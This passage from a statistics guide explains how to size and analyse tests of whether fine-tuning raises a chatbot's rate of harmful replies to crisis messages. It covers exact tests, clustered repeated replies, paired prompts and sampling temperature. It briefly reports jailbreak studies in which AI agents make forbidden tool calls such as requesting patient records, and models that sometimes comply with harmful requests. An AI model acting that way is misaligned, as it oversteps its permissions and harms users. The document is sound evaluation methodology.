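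The rule is most useful when the tester doesn't know the original rate well. Suppose a tester plans for a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% and collects 7,800 replies from each model, but the true rates are 0.1% and 0.2%. The rate has still doubled, but the tester can expect only about 23 harmful replies in total, and the power is about 37% instead of 80%. The tester could instead collect equal numbers of replies from both models until 70 are harmful in total. It is valid to fix this total in advance, but not to stop as soon as the gap between the models looks large, because chance will produce a large gap at some point in many studies where nothing has changed.

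### Exact tests

The formula assumes that the observed difference follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with 70 harmful replies but not with five. *Exact tests* calculate the probabilities directly from the counts. The best known is Fisher's exact test. When both models give the same number of replies, it amounts to treating each harmful reply as a coin toss that decides which model it came from, then calculating how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be.

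Fisher's test takes the total number of harmful replies as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the two models would be if fine-tuning made no difference. Five harmful replies are then like five coin tosses, with heads for the fine-tuned model and tails for the original. The *p-value* is the probability, if the two rates are equal, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. All heads and all tails each have probability 1/32, so a split of 0 against 5 has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 0 against 6 has a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, which is below the threshold.

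The coin is a very slight simplification, because each harmful reply uses up one of a model's n replies. The exact probability that k of t harmful replies come from the fine-tuned model, as Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, set it out in general form, is

C(n, k) × C(n, t − k) / C(2n, t)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 500 replies per model, this changes the p-value for 0 against 6 only from 0.0313 to 0.0308.

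Fisher's test cannot show a significant change when the two models give five or fewer harmful replies in total, however those replies are divided between them. For a significant increase, the fine-tuned model must give at least eight harmful replies if the original gives one, at least ten if it gives two, and at least 15 if it gives five. In the running example with 500 replies per model, the total is five or fewer about 70% of the time, and the test detects the doubling in only about 2% of studies.

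With 70 harmful replies in total from the two models, the test indicates a change if at least 44 come from one model. If fine-tuning doubled the rate of harmful replies, about 47 of the 70 would be expected to come from the fine-tuned model, and the chance of reaching 44 is about 79%.

### Less conservative tests

Fisher's test is *conservative*, meaning it produces fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. If both models have a harm rate of 0.3% and give 500 replies each, about 0.2% of studies produce a false alarm, although the threshold allows 5%. This gap reduces the test's power. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the conservatism mainly to the coarseness of the counts. For example, five harmful replies can be split between the models in only six ways, and even the most uneven split, five to zero, has a p-value above 0.05.

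In the 1940s, George Barnard proposed a test that lets the total number of harmful replies vary. For every harm rate the two models might share, it calculates the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the highest of these chances is the p-value. With samples of 500, the chance that one model gives no harmful replies while the other gives five or more is at most about 2%, whatever rate they share. Fisher's figure of 6.25% is higher because it covers only studies with exactly five harmful replies in total, and most studies have some other total. A result of 0 against 5 is significant at the 5% level under a Barnard test that ranks results by how many standard errors the difference in harm rates is from zero.

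Boschloo's test works the same way but ranks the possible results by their Fisher p-values. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, report that it is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's test while keeping false alarms within the stated limit. Baas and colleagues calculated the gain for two groups of 150 with true rates of 1% and 8%, at a one-sided threshold of 2.5%. Fisher's test had 81.2% power, a version of Boschloo's test had 87.2%, and a version of Barnard's had 88.7%.

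Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this extra power is worth having. Frank Yates defended Fisher's test by arguing that the total number of harmful replies provides almost no information about which model is worse, so a test should treat it as fixed. He also thought that critics cared too much about fixed significance thresholds, and that researchers should simply report p-values. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* counters that fixing the total can lose as much as 26% of the information. Yates's objection to thresholds is reasonable for published research, where readers can weigh a p-value of 0.06 for themselves. But a developer who has set a threshold in advance for releasing a model has to decide by it, and will miss more regressions with a less powerful test.

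The *mid-p* version of Fisher's test is a simple compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 0 against 5, it gives a p-value of 0.031 instead of 0.0625. Its false-alarm rate can exceed 5%, but Fay and Hunsberger cite a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate in which it stayed at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of cases. Baas and colleagues recommend mid-p for samples too large for their own test, which takes hours to compute beyond about 300 observations. A comparison of crisis replies will nearly always be larger than that.

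The choice of test matters less as harmful replies accumulate. For 15 harmful replies in 5,000 against 30 in 5,000, Fisher's p-value is 0.036 and the mid-p value is 0.026, so the tester reaches the same conclusion either way. In the running example, a standard correction for coarse counts raises the number of replies needed to guarantee 80% power with Fisher's test from 7,800 to about 8,500. The mid-p test needs close to 7,800.

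If both models answer the same prompts, the exact McNemar test has the same weakness. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reanalysed a medical study of 21 patients in which the exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gave 0.039. The paper advises against ever reporting the exact version.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

Unlike a two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction, a one-sided test checks only for a rise. At the same 5% threshold, a one-sided test replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.645, which reduces the number of replies needed per model from 7,800 to about 6,150. It also makes a rise from 0 harmful replies before fine-tuning to 5 after it significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

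A one-sided 5% test needs fewer replies than a two-sided 5% test because it allows more false alarms. If the rate of harmful replies has not changed, the two-sided test falsely detects a rise 2.5% of the time, and the one-sided test does so 5% of the time. A one-sided test at 2.5% needs the same 7,800 replies as the two-sided test at 5%, so readers can't tell how strict a test was from its threshold unless the report also says whether it was one-sided or two-sided.

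A one-sided test makes sense if the only question is whether to block a release, since the developer would release the model whether harm fell or stayed the same. But fine-tuning can also reduce harm, as it did for some of the models that Cheung and Yang tested, and a two-sided test lets the developer claim an improvement too. The tester has to choose between the tests before seeing the data. Checking which model looks worse and then running a one-sided test in that direction doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%.

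Fay and Hunsberger show that, for some exact tests, halving a two-sided p-value does not give a valid one-sided p-value, because these tests divide the allowance for error unequally between the two directions. Halving is valid for Fisher's test when both groups have the same number of replies, because the test is then symmetrical.

### The minimum detectable effect

Often the budget comes first, and the tester has to work with a fixed number of replies. The formula then runs in reverse. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true rise that a test of a given size would detect with the chosen power. It equals 2.80 standard errors, but the standard error itself depends on the fine-tuned model's rate, so the tester has to solve a quadratic equation or try values until both sides agree. These are the results for an original rate of 0.3%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% threshold:

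| Replies per model | Lowest fine-tuned rate the test would detect | Multiple of the original rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3% | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.69% | 2.3 |
| 7,800 | 0.60% | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.47% | 1.6 |

A test can still detect a smaller rise, but is less likely to. With 5,000 replies per model, the power to detect a doubling is about 61%. According to the table, a developer who reports no significant change after 500 replies per model has shown only that a rise to 2.3% or more is unlikely. Showing that fine-tuning did no harm requires a different calculation, which a later section explains.

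Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) publish a table of this kind in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, for their search for hidden biases in language models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They gave each model two versions of the same application and counted how often the decision changed. With 1,600 pairs, they could detect a difference as small as 3.1 percentage points at a 5% threshold. But they tested dozens of possible biases per model, so they had to use a much stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms overall. At 0.1%, the smallest detectable difference rises to 4.6 points. At that threshold, the running example would require about 17,000 replies per model.

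Their figures assume that the two decisions differ in 20% of pairs, so they do not apply to rare harm. With harm rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, the two models' replies can differ in harmfulness on at most 0.9% of prompts. Any published table of minimum effects depends on a similar assumption about how common the outcome is.

### The power of existing safety tests

Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight public test suites. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons using its number of prompts, assuming that a model gives harmful output 1% of the time and an improved version 0.5% of the time. The share of comparisons that detected the improvement ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520.

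These figures come from a one-sided 5% test, which requires 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. A two-sided test requires 4,670 and lowers the power of XSTest to about 7% and that of SafetyBench to about 47%.

The audit covers only the size of the test suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measured them, and not all the suites test for harmful output. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages are best read as the power of any test with that many independent prompts. They overstate the power to detect harm in crisis replies, where it is rarer. A two-sided test of 2,100 prompts would have only about 31% power to detect a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. At an assumed harm rate of 8%, though, half of the eight suites had adequate power to detect a halving of that rate.

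### Standard effect sizes

Researchers who don't know what rates to expect often plan around a standard effect size instead. For proportions the usual one is Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₀)

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where proportions vary less from sample to sample, so detecting a given h takes about the same number of observations at any starting rate. By Cohen's convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

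In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer that detects signs of risk in a conversation and guides the chatbot's response. Most of them work for Sword Health, the company that makes the layer. They compared two chatbots with and without it, and licensed psychologists judged whether each response to a risk was appropriate. They had no earlier data, so they chose h = 0.20 as the smallest effect that would matter clinically. To detect this effect with 80% power at a two-sided 5% threshold, they needed at least 197 conversations containing risk for each chatbot.

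The number matches (2.80 / 0.20)², rounded up. It applies to the paired design, in which the same conversation continues with and without the layer. Two independent sets would each need twice as many conversations, about 393.

An h of 0.20 was a reasonable target for the outcome studied. Starting from 50%, it corresponds to a rise of about 10 percentage points, which a clinician could well consider the smallest worthwhile improvement. The estimated effects were far larger. In the study's statistical model, the layer raised the probability of an appropriate response from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat (h of about 0.6) and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B (h of about 1.3).

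Using the same target for rare harm would be a serious mistake. Starting from a harm rate of 0.3%, an h of 0.20 means a rise to about 2.4%, or eight times as many harmful replies. A doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% has an h of only 0.045, less than a quarter of the 0.20 that Cohen labelled small. Cohen's h measures how easy a change is to detect, and its labels don't account for how many people the change would hurt.

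A tester who borrowed the figure of 197 and collected that many independent replies from each model would expect fewer than two harmful replies in total if fine-tuning doubled the harm rate. The chance of seeing at least six, the minimum that Fisher's test requires, would be about 1%. It is safer to plan from the harm rates, starting with the largest rise the developer would be willing to miss.

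## Differences between prompts and repeated replies to the same prompt

The 7,800 replies per model needed to detect a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% have to be independent. A tester could get them by writing 7,800 crisis prompts and taking one reply to each. But realistic prompts take clinicians time to write, so most testers would rather write 780 and sample ten replies to each. The model generates each of the ten separately, but all ten answer the same message. If the model handles that message badly, several of them may be harmful, and they provide less evidence about crisis prompts in general than harmful replies to several different messages would.

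### How unevenly harm is spread

Each prompt has its own probability of drawing a harmful reply. To measure how much these probabilities vary, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 requests for harmful content to five small open models and sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single reply using the most probable token at each step, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Olmo gave no harmful reply to the other 82% of requests in 10,000 attempts each, so by the rule of three the harm probability of a typical one is below about 0.03%. They also found that innocent rewording could shift a request's harm probability by orders of magnitude.

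People in crisis write different messages from these, but the results of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that harmful replies are spread just as unevenly across crisis messages. The worst model they tested, grok-4-fast, gave no harmful replies in 531 answers to people having an anxiety crisis, while 17.51% of its answers about self-harm were harmful.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of a harmful reply to any one prompt in a set rises predictably with the number of prompts. A small set is therefore likely to miss the prompts that a model handles worst.

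In the running example, an average of 0.3% could mean that every prompt draws a harmful reply 0.3% of the time, or that 3% of prompts draw one 10% of the time and the rest never do. The two models would give harmful replies at the same average rate, but a tester who repeats prompts would need very different sample sizes to measure that rate.

### Splitting the variance

Miller treats the score on a question as the sum of the question's own long-run average and a random remainder, whose variances add. Write pᵢ for the harm probability of prompt i and p for the average over all prompts. The variance of one reply to a randomly chosen prompt is then

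p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the between-prompt variance, and the second is the within-prompt variance, which comes from the randomness of the model's replies. If 3% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the total variance of 0.002991 splits into 0.000291 between prompts and 0.0027 within them.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total variance, here 0.000291 / 0.002991, or about 0.1. If one reply to a prompt is harmful, the chance that another reply to the same prompt is also harmful is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall harm rate. When harm is rare, this chance is close to ρ. With a harm rate of 0.3% and a ρ of 0.1, it is 10.3%.

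Now suppose the tester samples N prompts and takes m replies to each. Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of the replies but leaves the choice of prompts untouched, so only the within-prompt term shrinks:

variance of the measured rate = [Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m] / N

Replacing the two terms by ρ × p(1 − p) and (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p) gives

variance of the measured rate = p(1 − p) / (Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

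The first factor is what the variance would be if all Nm replies were independent. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

### The beta-binomial model

The design effect depends only on the variance of the harm probabilities, but a tester needs their whole distribution to calculate other quantities, such as the chance of a clean result. Testers usually use the *beta-binomial model*, in which each prompt's harm probability comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the number of harmful replies to that prompt follows the binomial formula. The average harm rate is a / (a + b), and ρ is 1 / (a + b + 1).

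An average harm probability of 0.3% with a ρ of 0.1 requires a = 0.027 and b = 8.973. Under this distribution, about 84% of prompts have a harm probability below 0.01%, about 5% are above 1%, and 0.7% are above 10%.

Kaur points out that clustering replies by prompt raises the chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the original model's harm rate is 0.3%, that chance is 21% for 520 independent replies. For ten replies to each of 52 prompts, with a within-prompt correlation ρ of 0.1, it is 34% under the beta-binomial model. Using the effective sample size of 274 in the ordinary binomial formula gives 44%, which is too high. Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model for the calculation.

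### Dividing 10,000 replies among prompts

With a budget of 10,000 replies, the tester could use 10,000 prompts once each, 1,000 prompts ten times each or 100 prompts a hundred times each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effects are 1, 1.9 and 10.9. The table gives the effective sample sizes for this ρ and for a lower and a higher one.

| Design | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
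| 1,000 prompts, 10 replies each | 9,170 | 5,260 | 1,820 |
| 100 prompts, 100 replies each | 5,030 | 920 | 200 |

All three designs should produce 30 harmful replies from the original model. Under the beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.1, these would come from about 30 prompts in the first design, 21 in the second and 7 in the third. In the third design, one unusually bad prompt among the 100 could change the measured rate a lot.

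As the number of replies per prompt grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of N/ρ, where N is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. For 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the ceiling is 1,000. If each model answers its own set of prompts, a test of that size can reliably detect an increase from a harm rate of 0.3% only if the rate rises at least fivefold.

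Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for harmful replies to crisis prompts. The high value in the table comes from tests of correctness. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p closely matches how accuracy varies across questions in math and coding tests. These parameters add up to 1, so ρ is 0.5. Wang notes that the findings may not apply to other kinds of tests.

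A tester can estimate ρ from a pilot study with at least two replies per prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts with ten replies each produce 30 harmful replies. Fifteen prompts have one, four have two, one has three and one has four. Comparing each harmful reply with the nine other replies to the same prompt gives 270 comparisons, and in 26 of them (9.6%) the other reply is also harmful. After a small correction for the overall harm rate, ρ is about 0.09. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only six prompts with more than one harmful reply, so a careful tester would also plan for a higher value.

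The variance of the prompts' observed rates overestimates Var(pᵢ), because those rates would vary by chance even if all prompts were equally risky. The tester has to subtract the variance due to chance. In Wang's check on a mathematics test with five answers per question, omitting this correction produced a typical error of 70% in the estimated between-question variance of the difference between two models, even with 2,000 questions.

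### When repeated replies still pay

For a fixed number of replies, using each prompt once gives the most precise average. Repeats become worthwhile when prompts cost much more than replies. If a new prompt costs C times as much as generating and judging one reply, the best number of replies per prompt is

m = √(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With a ρ of 0.1, it is worth sampling six replies per prompt if a prompt costs four times as much as a reply, and 30 if it costs 100 times as much. Beyond that, the money is better spent on new prompts.

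Repeated replies are also needed to find which prompts fail, and a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know this more than a precise average. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 65% in ten replies and 95% in 29. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for sampling many replies per prompt because a model that usually refuses but occasionally complies looks the same as a reliable one when each prompt gets only one to three replies.

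### These prompts, or prompts like these

The effective sample sizes above apply when a tester wants to know whether the model has become worse on prompts like the ones in the test. The prompts are then a sample from a larger population, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. A tester may instead want to know whether the model has become worse on exactly these prompts, for example because they make up a fixed set that every new version has to pass. In that case the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the variance is only

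average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Nm)

If ρ is 0.1, 100 replies to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to about 11,100 independent replies for estimating the rate of harmful replies to those prompts, but only about 920 for estimating the rate across similar prompts.

Suppose the original and fine-tuned models each give 30 harmful replies, distributed identically over the same few prompts, and the fine-tuned model gives another 30 on a single prompt where the original gave none. The totals are 30 and 60 in 10,000 replies to 100 prompts. Pooling all the replies gives a p-value of about 0.002. This is good evidence that the model has become worse on that one prompt, but not that its crisis replies have become worse in general, because the other 99 prompts show no change.

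Wang accepts the narrower analysis for cases such as a driving test with published questions, but argues that most tests are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions. Deciding whether to release a model nearly always requires the wider analysis, since no user will send exactly the test prompts. That analysis still covers only the population the prompts came from. If clinicians wrote all the prompts in fluent English, the result cannot be extended statistically to teenagers writing in slang.

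Prompts can also resemble one another. If a clinician writes five versions of each scenario, the versions are likely to succeed or fail together, so the tester should treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Miller's *clustered standard errors* account for this by adding up the correlations among all scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions.

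### Rates per prompt and rates per reply

Readers can easily confuse prompts with replies in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. According to Kaur, the card reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies.

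If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five replies was harmful, the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24% (one harmful reply to each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all 20 replies harmful). According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its replies, which is an example of within-prompt correlation. Users receive individual replies, so the rate per reply is closer to what a developer needs to know.

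The rate per prompt, meaning the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply, also rises with the number of replies to each prompt. In the beta-binomial example, where the harm rate is 0.3% per reply throughout, the rate per prompt is 0.3% after one reply, 2.1% after ten and 6.6% after a hundred. Two models' rates per prompt are therefore comparable only if both models gave the same number of replies to each prompt, and the number chosen can even change which model ranks as more harmful. In the study by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 replies per request it had answered more of them harmfully.

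The opposite mistake is to count repeated replies as if each had its own prompt. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did this when they calculated an interval of 0.14% to 0.90% for gpt-5-nano from three replies to each of 380 messages. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.2, the effective sample size is 950 and the interval widens to about 0.13% to 0.98%. If ρ is 0.5, the interval is 0.10% to 1.27%. If all three replies to a message always agree, the effective sample size is 380 and the interval is 0.08% to 1.62%. With only three replies per message, the error is small unless ρ is high.

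These adjusted intervals are approximations. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur suggests reporting a beta-binomial interval alongside the ordinary one.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether AI agents make forbidden tool calls, such as requesting patient records, under three different system prompts. They ran each of 42 jailbreak scenarios three times in each of two wordings, then pooled the results in a test that assumes independence. Each scenario therefore counts at least six times in a comparison, which gives a design effect of 3.5 for each rate if ρ is 0.5. The test also ignores the fact that all the system prompts were tested on the same scenarios. This second error works in the opposite direction, making the test less sensitive than it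 could be. The largest reported difference, 57 percentage points, is big enough to remain significant after almost any correction, but differences in rare harm are too small for that.

### Sending the same prompts to both models

The gain in precision from sending both models the same prompts depends on whether the prompts that trouble the original model also trouble the fine-tuned one. Miller gives the size of the saving:

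variance of the difference = sum of the separate variances − 2 × Cov / N

Here Cov is the covariance of the two models' harm probabilities, which is large when both models fail on the same prompts.

When each model gives one reply to each prompt, the standard analysis is McNemar's test. It uses only the prompts where exactly one model gave a harmful reply, and tests whether that model is equally likely to be either of the two. Suppose that, on the same 5,000 prompts, the original model gives 15 harmful replies and the fine-tuned model gives 30. If no prompt drew harmful replies from both models, the test compares 15 prompts with 30 and the exact p-value is 0.036, the same as Fisher's test gives for two separate samples. If ten prompts drew harmful replies from both, the test compares 5 prompts with 20 and the p-value falls to 0.004.

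How often that happens depends on how concentrated the harm is. The table shows how many prompts are needed to detect a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% with 80% power when each model gives one reply per prompt.

| Where the harm occurs | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| On all prompts, 0.3% before and 0.6% after | 7,800 |
| On 3% of prompts, 10% before and 20% after | 6,800 |
| On 1% of prompts, 30% before and 60% after | 4,700 |

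When harm is spread evenly across prompts, the original and fine-tuned models will almost never both fail on the same prompt, so testing them on the same prompts does not increase power. It also adds little power if fine-tuning causes harm on prompts that were safe before. But this pairing does not reduce power either, and it halves the number of prompts to write.

Pairing matters more when each prompt gets several replies, because it removes some of the between-prompt variance that repeated replies cannot reduce. The next table gives the power to detect the same doubling with 10,000 replies from each model and ρ = 0.1 for both. The correlation in the table is between the two models' harm probabilities on the same prompts.

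| Design | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts, correlation 0.5 | Same prompts, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 replies each | 63% | 76% | 90% |
| 100 prompts, 100 replies each | 16% | 25% | 74% |

The bell-curve approximation used in the calculation is rough in the last row because so few prompts would show any harm. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on popular tests. A fine-tuned model is a modified copy of the original, so its scores may well correlate more strongly with the original's.

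If the correlation is high, ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts are almost as good as one reply to each of 10,000. Wang found the same pattern on correctness tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result with an unpaired test and one answer per problem. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem to between 2 and 4.

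### Analysing several replies per prompt

McNemar's test does not suit data with several replies per prompt, because pairing the two models' replies one by one would count each prompt many times. The simplest remedy, which Miller recommends, is to subtract the original model's harm rate on each prompt from the fine-tuned model's, giving one difference per prompt. The average of these differences is the estimated change, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N. The tester does not need to know ρ, because the spread of the differences already reflects it.

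In the example where all the extra harm came from one prompt out of 100, that prompt's difference is 0.3 and the others are zero. The average difference and its standard error are both 0.003, so the change is exactly one standard error from zero. This would be true however many extra harmful replies there were to that prompt.

A *permutation test* does not rely on a bell-curve approximation. For each prompt, the tester swaps the labels "original" and "fine-tuned" on all the replies together with probability one half, then recalculates the overall difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference can arise when the labels mean nothing. The p-value is the share of these relabelled differences that are at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. With the single bad prompt, the p-value is 1 because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the difference.

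If the tester instead shuffles individual replies between the models within each prompt, the p-value for the same data is well below 0.01. This tests whether anything changed on these particular prompts, but the right test for prompts like these in general is to swap whole prompts. A report that mentions only "a permutation test" omits whether replies or whole prompts were shuffled, which determines the result.

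A *mixed model* describes all the replies at once. In a common version, the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) are

α + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ) × F

where F is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. The term uᵢ represents how risky prompt i is, β is the typical effect of fine-tuning, and vᵢ is how far the effect on prompt i departs from it. Testers often leave out vᵢ, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning shifts every prompt's log-odds equally. Many replies to a few prompts then look like strong evidence about all prompts.

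Mixed models can handle more complicated designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to test items, instruction wording and repeated runs. Using more items, wordings or runs reduces the variance from that source, but collecting more replies does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method.

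When harm is rare, most prompts never draw a harmful reply, so the data barely determine how much uᵢ and vᵢ vary. The result can then depend on the software's assumption that they follow a bell curve. Prompt-level differences are easier to check and should come first.

### When only a handful of prompts show harm

The *cluster bootstrap* is another popular way to get an interval from repeated replies. The tester draws N prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keeps all of both models' replies to each one. The tester then recalculates the difference between the models and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling whole prompts preserves the correlation between replies to the same prompt, which resampling individual replies would not.

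This works well when many prompts contribute to the difference. Wang shows that the bootstrap then gives practically the same answer as the sign test, which, like McNemar's test, treats each differing prompt as a coin toss. But the derivation relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when only a few prompts differ.

Suppose each model gives ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the only harmful replies are four from the fine-tuned model, each to a different prompt. A bootstrap sample of the prompts misses all four about 1.8% of the time. Since this is less than 2.5%, the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero, and the tester would report a significant rise. But if fine-tuning had made no difference, all four harmful replies would come from the same model 12.5% of the time. This is the permutation test's p-value, and, like Fisher's test, the permutation test needs at least six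 such prompts for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Using the standard error of the prompt-level differences also gives a significant rise, since the change is 2.003 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold of 1.96.

The upper end of the interval is unreliable for a different reason. The bootstrap can only reuse prompts already in the set, so it can't account for harmful replies to types of message the set lacks. If one crisis message in 1,000 belongs to a type that gets a harmful reply half the time, that type alone adds 0.05 percentage points to the harm rate, but a set of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no messages of that type.

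For McNemar's test, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches from the bell-curve approximation to exact binomial probabilities when the two systems differ on fewer than 20 items. It is similarly reasonable to distrust the bootstrap when fewer than 20 prompts show any harm. In the running example, with ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts, only about 21 prompts should show any harm from the original model, so even a test of 20,000 replies is close to that threshold.

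## Sampling temperature and what it does to the measured rate

The rates of 0.3% and 0.6% in the running example hold at one sampling temperature. At another temperature, the same two models would have different harm rates, and a tester would need a different number of replies to tell them apart. A badly chosen temperature can hide a regression, and testing the two models at different temperatures can produce a gap that fine-tuning didn't cause.

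### How temperature rescales the probabilities

Before generating each token, a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token it could produce. The sampling software divides all the logits by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent form that starts from the probabilities at temperature 1, written pᵢ:

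pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens likelier, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most probable token at every step, a method called *greedy decoding*. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, because the software divides every logit by the same number.

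Suppose a reply depends on a single choice between a harmless option and a harmful one, and the harmful one has a probability of 0.3% at temperature 1, or odds of 0.003/0.997. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises those odds to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which reduces the probability to 0.025%. Greedy decoding never picks the harmful option. Detecting a doubling from 0.025% would take about 94,000 replies per model, 12 times as many as detecting a doubling from 0.3%.

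If fine-tuning doubles the rate from 0.3% to 0.6% at temperature 1, the rise at temperature 0.7 would be from 0.025% to 0.068%, a factor of 2.7. Lowering the temperature reduces both rates but increases the ratio between them. The table shows the rates for the same two models at different temperatures, with the number of replies needed for 80% power.

| Temperature | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Replies per model |
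|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.0009% | 0.0036% | 476,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.025% | 0.068% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2,900 |

Real replies involve hundreds of such choices, and every token in a harmful reply can be fairly probable. On some prompts the harmful option may be the most probable one, and then a lower temperature makes harm more common. Suppose the harm comes from 1% of prompts, on which the harmful option has a probability of 30% before fine-tuning and 60% after it. At temperature 1 the overall rates are 0.3% and 0.6%. Greedy decoding turns the 30% into 0% and the 60% into 100%, so the measured rates are 0% and 1%, and about 790 prompts would be enough to detect the rise instead of 4,700. If the harm comes from 3% of prompts and goes from 10% to 20% on each, greedy decoding shows no harm from either model. Testers can't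 work out the direction or size of the effect from the formula alone, so they have to measure it.

### What happens to refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary with temperature. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The flip rate in the table is the share of requests whose five replies at that temperature did not all get the same label.

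| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

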